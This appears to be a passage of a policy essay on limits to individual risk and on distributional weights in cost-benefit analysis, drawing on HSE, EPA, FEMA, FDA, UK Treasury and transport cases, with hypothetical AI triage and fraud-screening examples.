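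A majority vote could also conflict with priority to the worse off. Suppose success would add 20 years of life, the risk of death is 50%, and people vote only on their own life expectancy. The 78-year-old with 8 years left would vote for the launch and the 30-year-old would vote against it. Since the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, the launch would lose. A prioritarian could regard that as unfair to the people with the fewest years left. But if they won the vote, they would be imposing a 50% chance of death on younger people who had refused it, which is far above any ordinary limit on the risk one person may be made to bear.

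## Limiting the risk to any one person

Safety regulators seldom weight gains and losses by who receives them. Most instead protect the people in greatest danger with an individual risk limit. The best-known version is in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, including risks to the public. HSE bases such limits on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The table also draws on the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision on benzene, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), and on ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, which lists the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP).

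| Body | Who the limit protects | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 risk of death | One year |
| HSE | Workers | 1 in 1,000 risk of death | One year |
| HSE | Both, for a "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in a million risk of death | One year |
| EPA | The most exposed person | About 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer | 70 years |
| EPA | As many people as possible | About 1 in a million risk of cancer | 70 years |
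| ICRPaedia | Members of the public | 1 millisievert of radiation | One year |
| ICRPaedia | Workers | 20 millisieverts a year on average, never above 50 in one year | Five years |

The British limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, which adds up to about 1 in 143 over 70 years. The EPA figure is 1 in 10,000 over that whole period, so it is roughly 70 times stricter. The gap is wider still because the EPA figure includes cancers that people survive.

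### The British limits and the triage system

HSE sorts risks into three regions. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE does not usually ask for more precautions. In between, the risk is tolerable, meaning society will live with it for the benefits, provided whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

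The triage system adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly risk of death for each of the 100,000 badly understood callers. That is twice the limit for the public, so the system fails, although it saves a net 10 lives a year. To pass, the ambulance service would have to cut the deaths the system causes in this group from 20 a year to 10, and to reach the broadly acceptable region, it would have to cut them to one every ten years.

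An ambulance service would be borrowing these limits from nuclear power, where they originated. HSE calls them guidelines and not rigid benchmarks, and wrote in its nuclear guidance that other industries need not use exactly the same ones.

The result also depends on whose risk the assessor calculates. If the assessor averages 20 deaths a year over all 10.1 million people, the risk is 2 in a million, which is nearly negligible. HSE's gas safety example has the same weakness. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but the risk was higher for tenants, often young, whose landlords skipped safety checks. Averaging over the 100,000 callers can also mislead. If 10,000 of them have heart disease and suffer 15 of the 20 deaths, their risk is 1 in 667, which is too high even for workers.

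Another choice is whether the limit covers only the risk the AI adds or the total risk. In the earlier illustration, dispatchers' mistakes would have killed 12 of these callers a year without the AI. That exceeds the limit of 10, so switching the AI off would not be enough to meet it.

It is also hard to show that a system meets the limit. In a year's pilot with 10,000 callers it understands badly, the system would cause two extra deaths on average, but about one time in seven it would cause none. A pilot with no extra deaths is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

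HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the workers' limit. HSE derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and public concern usually forces action before a risk gets that high. HSE is stricter about new housing near major chemical sites, where it advises against most developments with a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, partly because refusing permission costs less than making existing homes safer. The same reasoning would justify a stricter limit for an AI system not yet deployed.

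### The benzene decision

In 1987 a US court told EPA to regulate dangerous air pollutants in two steps. The agency first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health. It could then consider costs and feasibility when setting a standard with an "ample margin of safety".

For the first step, EPA considered limiting the total number of cancer cases to one a year, limiting the most exposed person's lifetime risk to 1 in 10,000 or to 1 in a million, or judging case by case. It decided that no single measure was enough. The risk to the most exposed person does not show how many people are exposed, and a low risk to each of many people can still cause many cancers. The total number of cases does not show how those cases are distributed. EPA therefore presumes that a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person is the upper end of what is acceptable, but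 weighs it with the number of cases, the number of people at each level of risk and the strength of the evidence.

In the second step, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of 1 in a million or below. It required controls on benzene storage tanks that cut the most exposed person's risk from as much as 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000. It required no additional controls on vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants, where the most exposed person's risk was 2 in 100,000 and one case was expected every 300 years. Additional controls there would have cost about $200,000 a year and removed less than 1% more of the emissions.

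If the triage system kept running for 70 years, a badly understood caller would face a lifetime risk of about 1 in 72, roughly 140 times the EPA benchmark. The ambulance service could still copy the method by publishing how many people face each level of added risk alongside the total number of deaths.

### Radiation doses

Radiation regulators limit the dose each person receives, because they can measure a dose but cannot observe a small added risk of cancer. According to the Health Physics Society, ICRP set the limit for workers by judging that a lifetime dose of about 1 sievert (1,000 millisieverts) was tolerable, which comes to 20 millisieverts a year.

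The limits cover the sum of a person's exposures from the regulated sources in each category, so ten sites cannot each give a neighbour the full permitted dose. AI has no equivalent limit. If ten systems each add a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death for the same group of people, each is within the HSE limit for the public, but their combined risk of 1 in 2,000 exceeds it.

ICRP exempts patients from its dose limits, because a limit could stop a doctor from giving a scan or treatment that does the patient more good than harm. An ambulance service might claim the same exemption for triage. But patients benefit from the radiation they accept, whereas the badly understood callers bear a risk that benefits other people.

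Dose limits also show that a ceiling on risk can cover harms other than death. A welfare agency could decide that no honest claimant may face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of going months without payment because of an error. If 10,000 of 2 million honest claimants suffer this, as in the earlier example, the risk is 1 in 200 and fraud screening exceeds the limit.

A limit works alongside a duty to reduce risks below it, and the United States may soon drop that duty for radiation. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal would keep the dose limits, which for workers are 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, two and a half times ICRP's average limit (NRC, 2026). The rule it would remove is based on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds some cancer risk, and the NRC argues in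 the proposal that this assumption may make protection too conservative at low doses. The American Institute of Physics reports that licensees could also reject further precautions on cost grounds, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example threshold.

McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, quotes the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, denying that it is lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases without exceeding the limit, according to Fortune (2026). In triage, a service with a limit but no duty to reduce risk below it could let nine in every 100,000 badly understood callers die each year, even if a cheap fix would save them.

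### Contractualism and the size of a complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a moral argument for protecting individuals in this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his view, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, which means that small complaints from many people do not add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

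Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when the harm is only possible. In 1998 Scanlon did not discount the complaint by the probability of the harm. This seems to rule out air travel, because a plane will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint is much stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train. Scanlon answered that flying is permissible if airlines take reasonable care. Critics replied that even careful airlines know that some bystander will die.

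Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a person's complaint against a policy should weaken as the probability that it harms them falls. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a disabled leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick allows the second vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die, because it gives every child better prospects. If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children would die, those children could object and the doctors should use the first vaccine.

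Frick argues that choosing someone by lottery does not justify whatever is then done to them. Drawing one person by lot for a fatal medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but the person drawn could then object to the experiment itself.

The triage system fails on Frick's version. A badly understood caller can complain of an added 1 in 5,000 risk, while anyone who benefits from the system would lose only a three-in-a-million reduction in risk if the service refused it, so the caller's complaint is 67 times as strong. If complaints aren't discounted for probability, a caller whom the system kills and a patient whom it would have saved can each complain of losing their life. Scanlon lets numbers break such ties, so preventing 30 deaths while causing 20 would favour the system, unless causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Critics think discounting makes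 it too easy to impose small risks on crowds, but here it protects the minority of callers who are badly understood.

Contractualists compare complaints, so neither version produces a figure like 1 in 10,000. If the triage system cut everyone else's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000, their complaint about losing it would be five times as strong as the callers' complaint, so Frick's version would allow the system even though it would still breach the HSE limit.

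### Hansson on imposed risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have others put you at risk. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving, building and most other ordinary activities. Hansson's solution in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) is to let people exchange risks. A cyclist accepts the risk from delivery vans and gets deliveries, while the van driver accepts risks that other people create. Imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

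Hansson's condition can be stricter than a limit on individual risk. If the ambulance service cut the callers' added risk to 1 in 20,000, it would meet the HSE limit, but the callers would still bear a risk that doesn't benefit them. The service could meet Hansson's condition by using some of the time the AI saves to provide interpreters, if they reduced these callers' risk by more than the AI raised it. Hansson requires the arrangement to actually benefit the people exposed, whereas defenders of the potential-compensation test hope that losses even out over many decisions.

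The weak point is deciding what the system includes. The ambulance service could reply that callers the triage software understands poorly already benefit from hospitals, roads and the rest of the health service, but that reasoning would excuse almost any risk. If the system includes only the software, few risks could be justified.

### When a limit costs lives

Switching off the triage system to enforce the HSE limit would save 20 callers a year, but 30 other people would die. A utilitarian would reject this, and equal concern for everyone's life seems to support the same conclusion.

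Defenders of limits can reply that a system that exceeds the limit can usually be changed rather than abandoned. Suppose the system sends callers it understands poorly to a human. This takes up dispatchers' time, so the system prevents 24 deaths instead of 30, but it causes 8 instead of 20. Those callers' added risk falls to 1 in 12,500, which is within the limit, and the net saving rises from 10 lives to 16. An assessor who cared only about the total would also prefer this version, but might not look for it once the original had passed.

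This reply fails if no better version exists. The defender must then accept 10 more deaths a year to avoid making one group bear the risk for everyone else's safety. That position becomes harder to defend as the number grows, and few people would still hold it if the system saved 30,000 lives. HSE's allowance for exceptional reasons leaves room for such cases, so its limit works as a strong presumption against a risk.

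Limits can also waste money when assessors base them on worst cases. EPA assumes that the most exposed person breathes the highest predicted concentration of a pollutant 24 hours a day for 70 years, which hardly anyone does. HSE acknowledges that this kind of procedure overestimates risks and can lead to costs that are disproportionate to the benefits.

A limit on individual risk can also be too lenient if used alone. A system that added a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk for 10 million people would pass the HSE limit for the public and kill 500 people a year. Whoever sets a limit therefore also has to consider the total number of deaths.

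### A planner for automated vehicles

Engineers have combined a limit on individual risk with several ways of distributing risk in software for automated vehicles. The main early example is *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

Several times a second, a planner of this kind generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with a separate formula for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex.

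The planner then sorts the paths by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk, and it chooses one above the limit only if there is no alternative. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest score, which combines risk with speed and comfort. If every path breaches the limit, speed and comfort no longer count. The risk part of the score has four components:

- the average risk to all road users
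- the average gap between road users' risks
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable
- a reduction for road users who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules

A simplified example shows how the first two components interact. The risks are in millionths, and both components have equal weight.

| Path | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Cyclist | Average risk | Average gap | Score |
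|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass close and fast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This planner passes wide of the cyclist, whereas one that considered only average risk would pass close. But it scores the first and third paths equally, although the third is worse for two people and better for nobody. Parfit's objection to valuing equality for its own sake applies here, and the other components only partly address it.

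Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish one, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than other road users because a collision harms them more.

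The harm done in the simulated crashes was mostly consistent with these results, except that total harm to all other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so the researchers could not test the responsibility component. They gave the principles equal weights for the experiment and did not propose a value for the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should decide.

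The limit applies to a single manoeuvre, so whoever sets that value will have to allow for repetition. If automated vehicles pass a cyclist 2,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10 million risk of death each time, the cyclist faces a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, the same as the badly understood callers.

According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo argued in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the planner, which mixes principles, takes some of them out of context and that they can conflict in certain scenarios.

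Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from its own vehicle's point of view. A driver who has the vehicle in a blind spot cannot predict what it will do, so that driver may be in greater danger. Their planner also estimates how uncertain others are about its movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, it raised its own risk by 7% to 9% compared with a version that counted only its own risk, and reduced the average risk to each of the others by 8% to 22%. A version that counted only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put its own vehicle in too much danger. The score averages risk over the other road users, so it could still hide a high risk to one of them.

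Other researchers have built similar aims into systems that learn to drive by trial and error. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a training penalty for both average risk and large differences in risk between road users. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that a system with fewer crashes overall may still shift danger from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. For imminent crashes, Hölzer proposes the simpler rule that the vehicle should brake by default and not swerve, which would also keep it from steering into someone outside its path.

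## How government agencies have used distributional weights

Safety regulators have enforced limits on individual risk for decades, but few government agencies have used distributional weights in real decisions, even where official guidance allowed them.

### US guidance from 2003 to 2025

US agencies have to analyse the benefits and costs of major regulations, following Circular A-4 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the version issued on 17 September 2003, OMB required agencies to describe how benefits and costs fell on different groups, separately from the calculation of net benefits, but did not ask them to use distributional weights. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn reviewed analyses produced under this circular in *Incorporating Equity and Justice Concerns in Regulation* (2022). They found that many discussed distribution in some form, but hardly any calculated net benefits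 for specific groups.

On 9 November 2023 OMB replaced both circulars. The new versions let each agency choose whether to weight benefits and costs by income, using an elasticity of 1.4. The draft had met strong opposition from economists. Many of the outside experts who reviewed it for OMB advised against weights, among them Viscusi, who thought they would lead to wasteful spending. The economist Glenn Blomquist later asked, in the title of an article about the reviews, whether OMB had ignored a consensus. In August 2023 former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and former editors of its journal wrote to OMB, warning that in most cases agencies lacked "the experience or tools to do this", as Acland recounts.

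The new guidance lasted less than 15 months. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revoke the 2023 version of A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. On 8 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), which revoked the 2023 version of the circular on spending programmes with immediate effect and reinstated the 1992 version. Neither reinstated circular forbids weights, but an agency that used them would no longer have an official elasticity to cite and would have to defend its own.

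### FEMA's weights for buildings

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for projects that protect buildings from floods, earthquakes and other hazards. A project generally qualifies only if its benefits at least equal its costs. In 2024 FEMA built distributional weights into the software that applicants use to compare the two, so the software applied them automatically for every applicant in a poorer area.

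According to FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024), the software looks up the median household income of the building's census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, and applies the usual equity-weight formula with an elasticity of 1.4. A neighbourhood median of $30,000 gives a weight of 3.6, based on a national median of $75,149.

The software multiplies the cost of replacing the building by this weight. For a building of 2,000 square feet at $100 per square foot, the replacement cost of $200,000 becomes $720,000. FEMA compares this with a project cost of $775,411, the threshold it uses in a simplified procedure for buying out properties at risk. If the only benefit is avoiding the loss of the building, the weight raises the benefit-cost ratio from 0.26 to 0.93.

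This project still fails. FEMA's first version of the method, published six months earlier, used a threshold of $360,000 and slightly older income data. Under that version, the same building in a neighbourhood with an income of $30,000 passed easily.

| Median income of the neighbourhood | Weight (November 2024) | Ratio for a project costing $775,411 | Ratio in the May 2024 version, for a project costing $360,000 |
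|---|---|---|---|
| National median or above | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| $60,000 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| $40,000 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| $30,000 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Poorest in the data (about $2,500) | 3.7 | 0.95 | 2.1 |

A weight of 3.6 can make a failing project pass only if its unweighted benefit-cost ratio is at least 0.28. Projects usually have other benefits too, such as avoiding damage to a building's contents or the cost of housing its occupants elsewhere, and FEMA adds these without a weight.

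FEMA limited the weights at both ends. Without a ceiling, the poorest neighbourhood would have had a weight of 112, and the $200,000 building would have counted as $22m. FEMA set the ceiling at 3.7, which reduces the weights of neighbourhoods with a median income below about $29,500. These make up 4% of neighbourhoods and have 3% of the population. Under this ceiling, the $25,000 house in Viscusi's example would count as $92,500 instead of $116,400. FEMA would still be willing to spend up to $3.70 to save a dollar's worth of building in these neighbourhoods.

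The floor of 1.0 on the weights departs further from the theory. In a neighbourhood with an income of $150,000, the formula gives a weight of 0.38, which would cut the example's benefit-cost ratio from 0.26 to 0.10. FEMA decided not to penalise such areas because the ratio only determines whether a project is eligible, and states, tribes and territories choose which eligible projects to put first. But the floor makes spending look better overall, because the weights can raise benefits but never lower them, and costs are unweighted. FEMA expected more projects to qualify, and if its budget stays the same, they will compete for the same money.

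In the fraud screening case, an elasticity of 1.4 with no floor on the weights gives a weighted net loss of $282m. Under FEMA's limits, the taxpayers' weight can't fall below 1, so their gain keeps its full $200m value and the net loss is $196m. The floor reduces the loss by $86m, even though the same people gain and the same people are harmed.

FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) explains why the agency weighted only buildings. Many of the other standard values in the software were averages for the whole population, so they already had weights built into them, and others were too complicated to take apart. OMB gave the first of these reasons for not weighting a uniform value of a statistical life.

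Using neighbourhood income also creates errors. A landlord on $300,000 who owns a block of flats in a poor area gets the weight meant for the tenants. Tenants who would have had to move out also gain from the protection, but the cost of replacing the building would fall mainly on the owner.

Vought's memorandum removed the spending guidance that FEMA had cited for its weights, but did not mention FEMA or order any agency to change its software. Before relying on the multiplier, an applicant should check whether the current version of the software still applies it.

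### The talc rule

On 27 December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed requiring manufacturers of cosmetics containing talc to use standard methods to test for asbestos, a carcinogen that can occur in talc deposits. It was the first proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, with a weighted analysis. The analysis is in an appendix to FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products*. Acland, who worked at the agency that year, took part in the weighting.

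The analysts calculated one weight for each group that would gain or lose. Acland calls this a population weight, and it equals the group's weighted total divided by its unweighted total. The analysts did not know how much more each household would pay, so they weighted the number of ounces it bought, which they had records of. They assumed that the price of every ounce would rise by the same amount, which makes the extra payment proportional to the ounces bought. The earlier example used claimants' weeks without payment in the same way.

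The weight was 1.40 for benefits to consumers and 1.96 for costs to consumers. Both groups buy these cosmetics, but the households that would pay most had lower incomes, on average, than those that would benefit most. Acland illustrates the effect with invented totals. If consumers gained $10m and paid $9m, the rule would have a net benefit of $1m. After weighting, the gain would be worth $13.97m and the cost $17.61m, a net cost of more than $3.6m. With these weights, the benefits to consumers have to exceed their costs by 40% for the weighted totals to be equal. This undermines the common argument that weights are unnecessary when the same people pay and benefit.

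Weighting is also difficult if the benefits are largely cancers prevented, because OMB had told agencies not to weight the single value they place on a death prevented. Acland acknowledges that average values for risks to life complicate weighting but leaves the problem for other work. If the benefits were given a weight of 1, they would have to be almost twice the costs to consumers.

The costs that firms could not pass on to consumers fell on their owners. The weight for owners was 1.03, although Acland had expected it to be low because shareholders are usually rich. Households that own shares had a weight of only 0.45, but Acland estimates that nonprofit organisations, such as university endowments, hold almost 40% of US equities, and assumes that their work benefits everyone equally. A benefit spread evenly over the population has a weight of 2.04, because the very high weights of the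 poorest people pull the average up. The weight for owners therefore depends heavily on the 40% figure and on who benefits from university endowments. If the benefits go mostly to people on above-median incomes, it falls well below 1.

FDA never put the rule into effect. The agency withdrew it on 28 November 2025 because public comments had raised points that needed further consideration, according to its *Talc* page. The announcement did not mention weights. *FDA Withdraws "Standardized" Asbestos Testing Proposal for Talc-Containing Cosmetics* (2025), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency intends to re-examine the rule and issue it again, and that campaign groups feared weaker testing requirements.

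### Heat at work and pay in Head Start

In work for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, Acland has since applied the same method to two other rules from 2024. These are an outside economist's reanalyses, and the agencies themselves had published unweighted figures.

The first rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed in August 2024, would require employers to protect workers from heat. The agency estimated benefits of $9.2bn, from fewer deaths, injuries and illnesses, and costs of $7.8bn. To estimate the incomes of the workers who would benefit, Acland used a national census survey to identify people in hot jobs, industries and states. The weight on their benefits was 1.02. Most workers exposed to heat did not have very low-paid jobs or live in very poor households.

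Acland estimated that consumers would bear about 44% of the costs through higher prices, with a weight of 1.05, and that firms' owners would bear the rest, with a weight of 0.85. The combined weight on costs is 0.94 (0.44 × 1.047 + 0.56 × 0.852). Weighting raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.18 to about 1.28, and the rule passes either way. Acland had expected a much larger change. Whether risks to life are weighted makes almost no difference here, because the weight on the benefits is so close to 1.

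The second rule, from August 2024, required higher pay for staff in Head Start, the federal preschool programme for children from low-income families. The measured benefits were $1.18bn and the cost to taxpayers was $1.89bn, a ratio of 0.62. Acland had expected the teachers' weight to be above 1 because they earn little, but many have partners who earn much more, so it was 0.71. The taxpayers' weight was lower, at 0.51.

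Acland reports that the weighted benefit is $980m and the weighted cost $960m, so the rule just breaks even. The published weight of 0.713 reproduces the cost but not the benefit. Multiplying the unweighted benefit of $1.18bn by 0.713 gives $841m, so the benefit-cost ratio would be about 0.87 and the rule would fail. To reach $980m, the average weight on the benefits would have to be 0.83. The difference could come from a separate weight that Acland calculated for non-teaching staff but did not publish. If a third of the benefit went to these staff, for example, their weight would have to be about 1.07. Until that weight is available, the claim that the rule breaks even is unconfirmed.

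| Rule | Weight on benefits | Weight on costs | Ratio before weighting | Ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talc testing | 1.40 (consumers) | 1.96 (consumers), 1.03 (firms' owners) | Not given | Not given |
| Heat at work | 1.02 (workers) | 0.94 (consumers and owners) | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Head Start pay | 0.71 (teachers) | 0.51 (taxpayers) | 0.62 | 0.87 with the teachers' weight, 1.015 as Acland reports it |

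The gap matters less if better pay for teachers also helps the children. The government did not count any benefit to them, and economists disagree about whether there is one. With the teachers' weight alone, the rule falls $121m short. But families with children in Head Start have a weight of 4.17, so a benefit to the children worth $29m before weighting, about 1.5% of what taxpayers pay, would close the gap. The case for the rule then depends much more on whether better pay helps the children at all than on the exact weight for teachers.

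In May 2026 the government proposed removing Head Start's wage requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *Head Start Cuts Staff Wage Rules to Save Billions* (2026). The government expected the change to save over $2bn and let programmes serve more children. The National Institute for Early Education Research argues against the change, and reports in *The Real Cost of Rolling Back Head Start Wage Requirements* (2026) that staff turnover fell from 19% to 17% between 2024 and 2025, and unfilled places from 13% to 8%. The pay rules may have caused these improvements, but a comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the wider job market.

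### What the UK tells its departments to do

UK officials have had advice on weights for much longer. The current advice, in the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, depends on how much a proposal affects distribution. Officials can describe small effects in words. For significant effects, they should set out each group's benefits and costs, which they can do in unweighted monetary values. If redistribution is an objective, or the effects are highly significant, they should also estimate how the proposal affects each group's welfare.

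HM Treasury allows analysts to apply distributional weights to costs and benefits but does not require it. Analysts who use weights must adjust incomes for household size and show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones. An official appraising fraud screening would therefore report both a net gain of $50m and a net loss of $251m. The Treasury has no rule about which figure should take precedence. It defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes distribution, and it tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold.

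Recent reform of the Green Book has focused on places rather than incomes. The government reviewed it in 2025 after years of complaints that it held back investment outside London and the south-east. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) lists six actions, including shorter guidance and business cases for whole places, which the government is testing in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth. None of the six concerns income weights. A business case for a whole place can draw attention to a poor town, but it doesn't show whether the gains go to the town's poor residents.

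### The Department for Transport's trial

The Department for Transport has tried to turn the Treasury's advice into a working method. It asked the consultancy Systra and the University of Leeds to review its proposals, and published their study in May 2026 (Department for Transport, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, 2026). According to Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, government bodies around the world rarely use distributional weights in official work, and none uses them in transport.

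The department's models count trips, but few include travellers' incomes. Its trial method therefore used trip type as a proxy for income. It assigned a weighted value to an hour saved by, for example, a rail commuter or a car driver on a leisure trip, using survey data on the people who make such trips. The department tested the method on two real schemes and two hypothetical fare cuts.

| Scheme | Measure | Without weights | With weights |
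|---|---|---|---|
| A428 Black Cat road scheme | Total benefits | £555m | £541m |
| Trans-Pennine rail upgrade | Total benefits | £5,767m | £6,452m |
| Rail fare cut (hypothetical) | Benefit-cost ratio | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Bus fare cut (hypothetical) | Benefit-cost ratio | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The bus fare cut gains most, as expected, because the poorest fifth of the population take almost four times as many local bus trips outside London as the richest fifth. Surprisingly, the method also adds almost £700m to the benefits of the rail upgrade, even though the richest fifth make more than three times as many rail trips as the poorest.

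This happens because the method changes two things at once. The department currently values an hour saved on the way to work at £11.28 in 2014 prices, however people travel. That single value already contains a set of weights, as a single value for everyone's life does. The trial method first replaces it with what each kind of traveller would pay, then applies the weights. For leisure trips by rail, the first step raises the value so much that it is still £12.73 an hour after weighting, compared with the standard £5.31.

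For bus commuters, the same two steps cut the value of commuting time from £11.28 an hour to £4.79. The value for car commuters stays at £10.85. Batley applies these values to a bus lane that saves bus commuters 2,000 hours and costs car commuters 1,500. At the standard value, the lane has a net benefit of about £5,600. With the trial values, the bus users' gain is worth about £9,600 and the drivers' loss about £16,300, for a net loss of £6,700. To break even, the lane would have to save bus commuters 2.3 minutes for every minute that drivers lose. Batley warns that opponents could use such figures to demand the removal of existing bus lanes.

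A method meant to help poorer people would then count against the form of transport they use most. Income alone can't explain this. If the value people put on their time rises no faster than their income, a weight with an elasticity of 1.3 more than offsets the difference, so an hour should count for more when the traveller is poorer. The low figure for buses must come from other differences between the two groups, or from poor data. Batley suspects the problem is the income data, which become unreliable once analysts divide travellers by type of trip, distance and region. In one set of results, commuters in the East of England gained most from the weights for both car and bus, although the region has the third-highest median income.

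The review recommends weighting income groups directly, which would require new models that take longer to run. It also considers who ends up with the benefit. A faster train may let landlords near the station charge higher rents, so part of the passengers' gain passes to people with lower weights. The department assumed that 26% of the benefit to commuters goes to owners of land and capital, whose weight is 0.76. If the commuters have a weight of 2, this assumption lowers the average weight on the benefit to about 1.68. The reviewers looked for evidence to replace such assumptions but could not find enough.

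Weighting would also disrupt how the department labels schemes as good or poor value, because a weighted benefit-cost ratio is on a different scale from an unweighted one. Batley argues that a weighted ratio can be used to rank schemes but not, on its own, to decide whether one is worth building. The review still supports further work, and recommends that the department reassess the schemes it has already considered, using weights, to see which decisions would have changed.

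### Germany's weights for climate damage

Germany has instead used weights to value harm to people in other countries. The German Environment Agency advises public bodies on what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society. Its *Methodenkonvention 3.1* (2020) put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at €195 if people today count for slightly more than later generations, and at €680 if all generations count equally. Both figures include equity weights, because much of the damage will fall on people in poorer countries, where a lost euro does more harm.

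Suppose a drought costs €100 to a farmer who earns €5,000 a year, and the average German earns €50,000. With an elasticity of 1, the loss counts as €1,000 if the reference is average German income, but only €250 if it is a world average income of €12,500. In fraud screening, the choice of reference income doesn't affect the result, because the weights apply to both sides of the comparison. With climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions is usually in unweighted German euros, so the reference income has to be German too, or the comparison will understate the harm.

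If €1 is worth ten times as much to the farmer, the German government should send large sums abroad as well as reduce emissions. Few voters would accept that conclusion. Defenders of the weights can reply that a country has a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to give aid, but the weights do not include this harm–benefit asymmetry.

### AI rules, and why agencies seldom use weights

No assessment of an AI rule appears to have used distributional weights. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated what compliance would cost firms, but described the benefits to the people affected mostly in words, and an assessor cannot weight a benefit that has no figure. An AI rule also covers many systems that harm different people. The fraud screener harms claimants, while the triage system harms callers of any income, so a single weight for everyone harmed by high-risk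 AI would fit neither group. It is therefore much easier to calculate a weight for one deployment than for a whole law.

The most obvious reason agencies rarely use weights outside AI is that nobody has required them. US agencies had the option to use weights for less than 15 months, and a major rule usually takes years to write. UK departments still have the option. An analyst who uses weights has to defend the elasticity and the income data and may delay the project, while leaving weights out is normal practice.

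Many agencies also believe that they have already dealt with part of the problem. FEMA's average values, the single value of a statistical life and the UK's standard value of commuting time all value benefits to poorer people more highly than their own willingness to pay would. Officials therefore have to work out which weights these values already contain before adding explicit ones. The transport trial shows that an agency can get strange results when it splits an average value into its parts and recombines them with weights.

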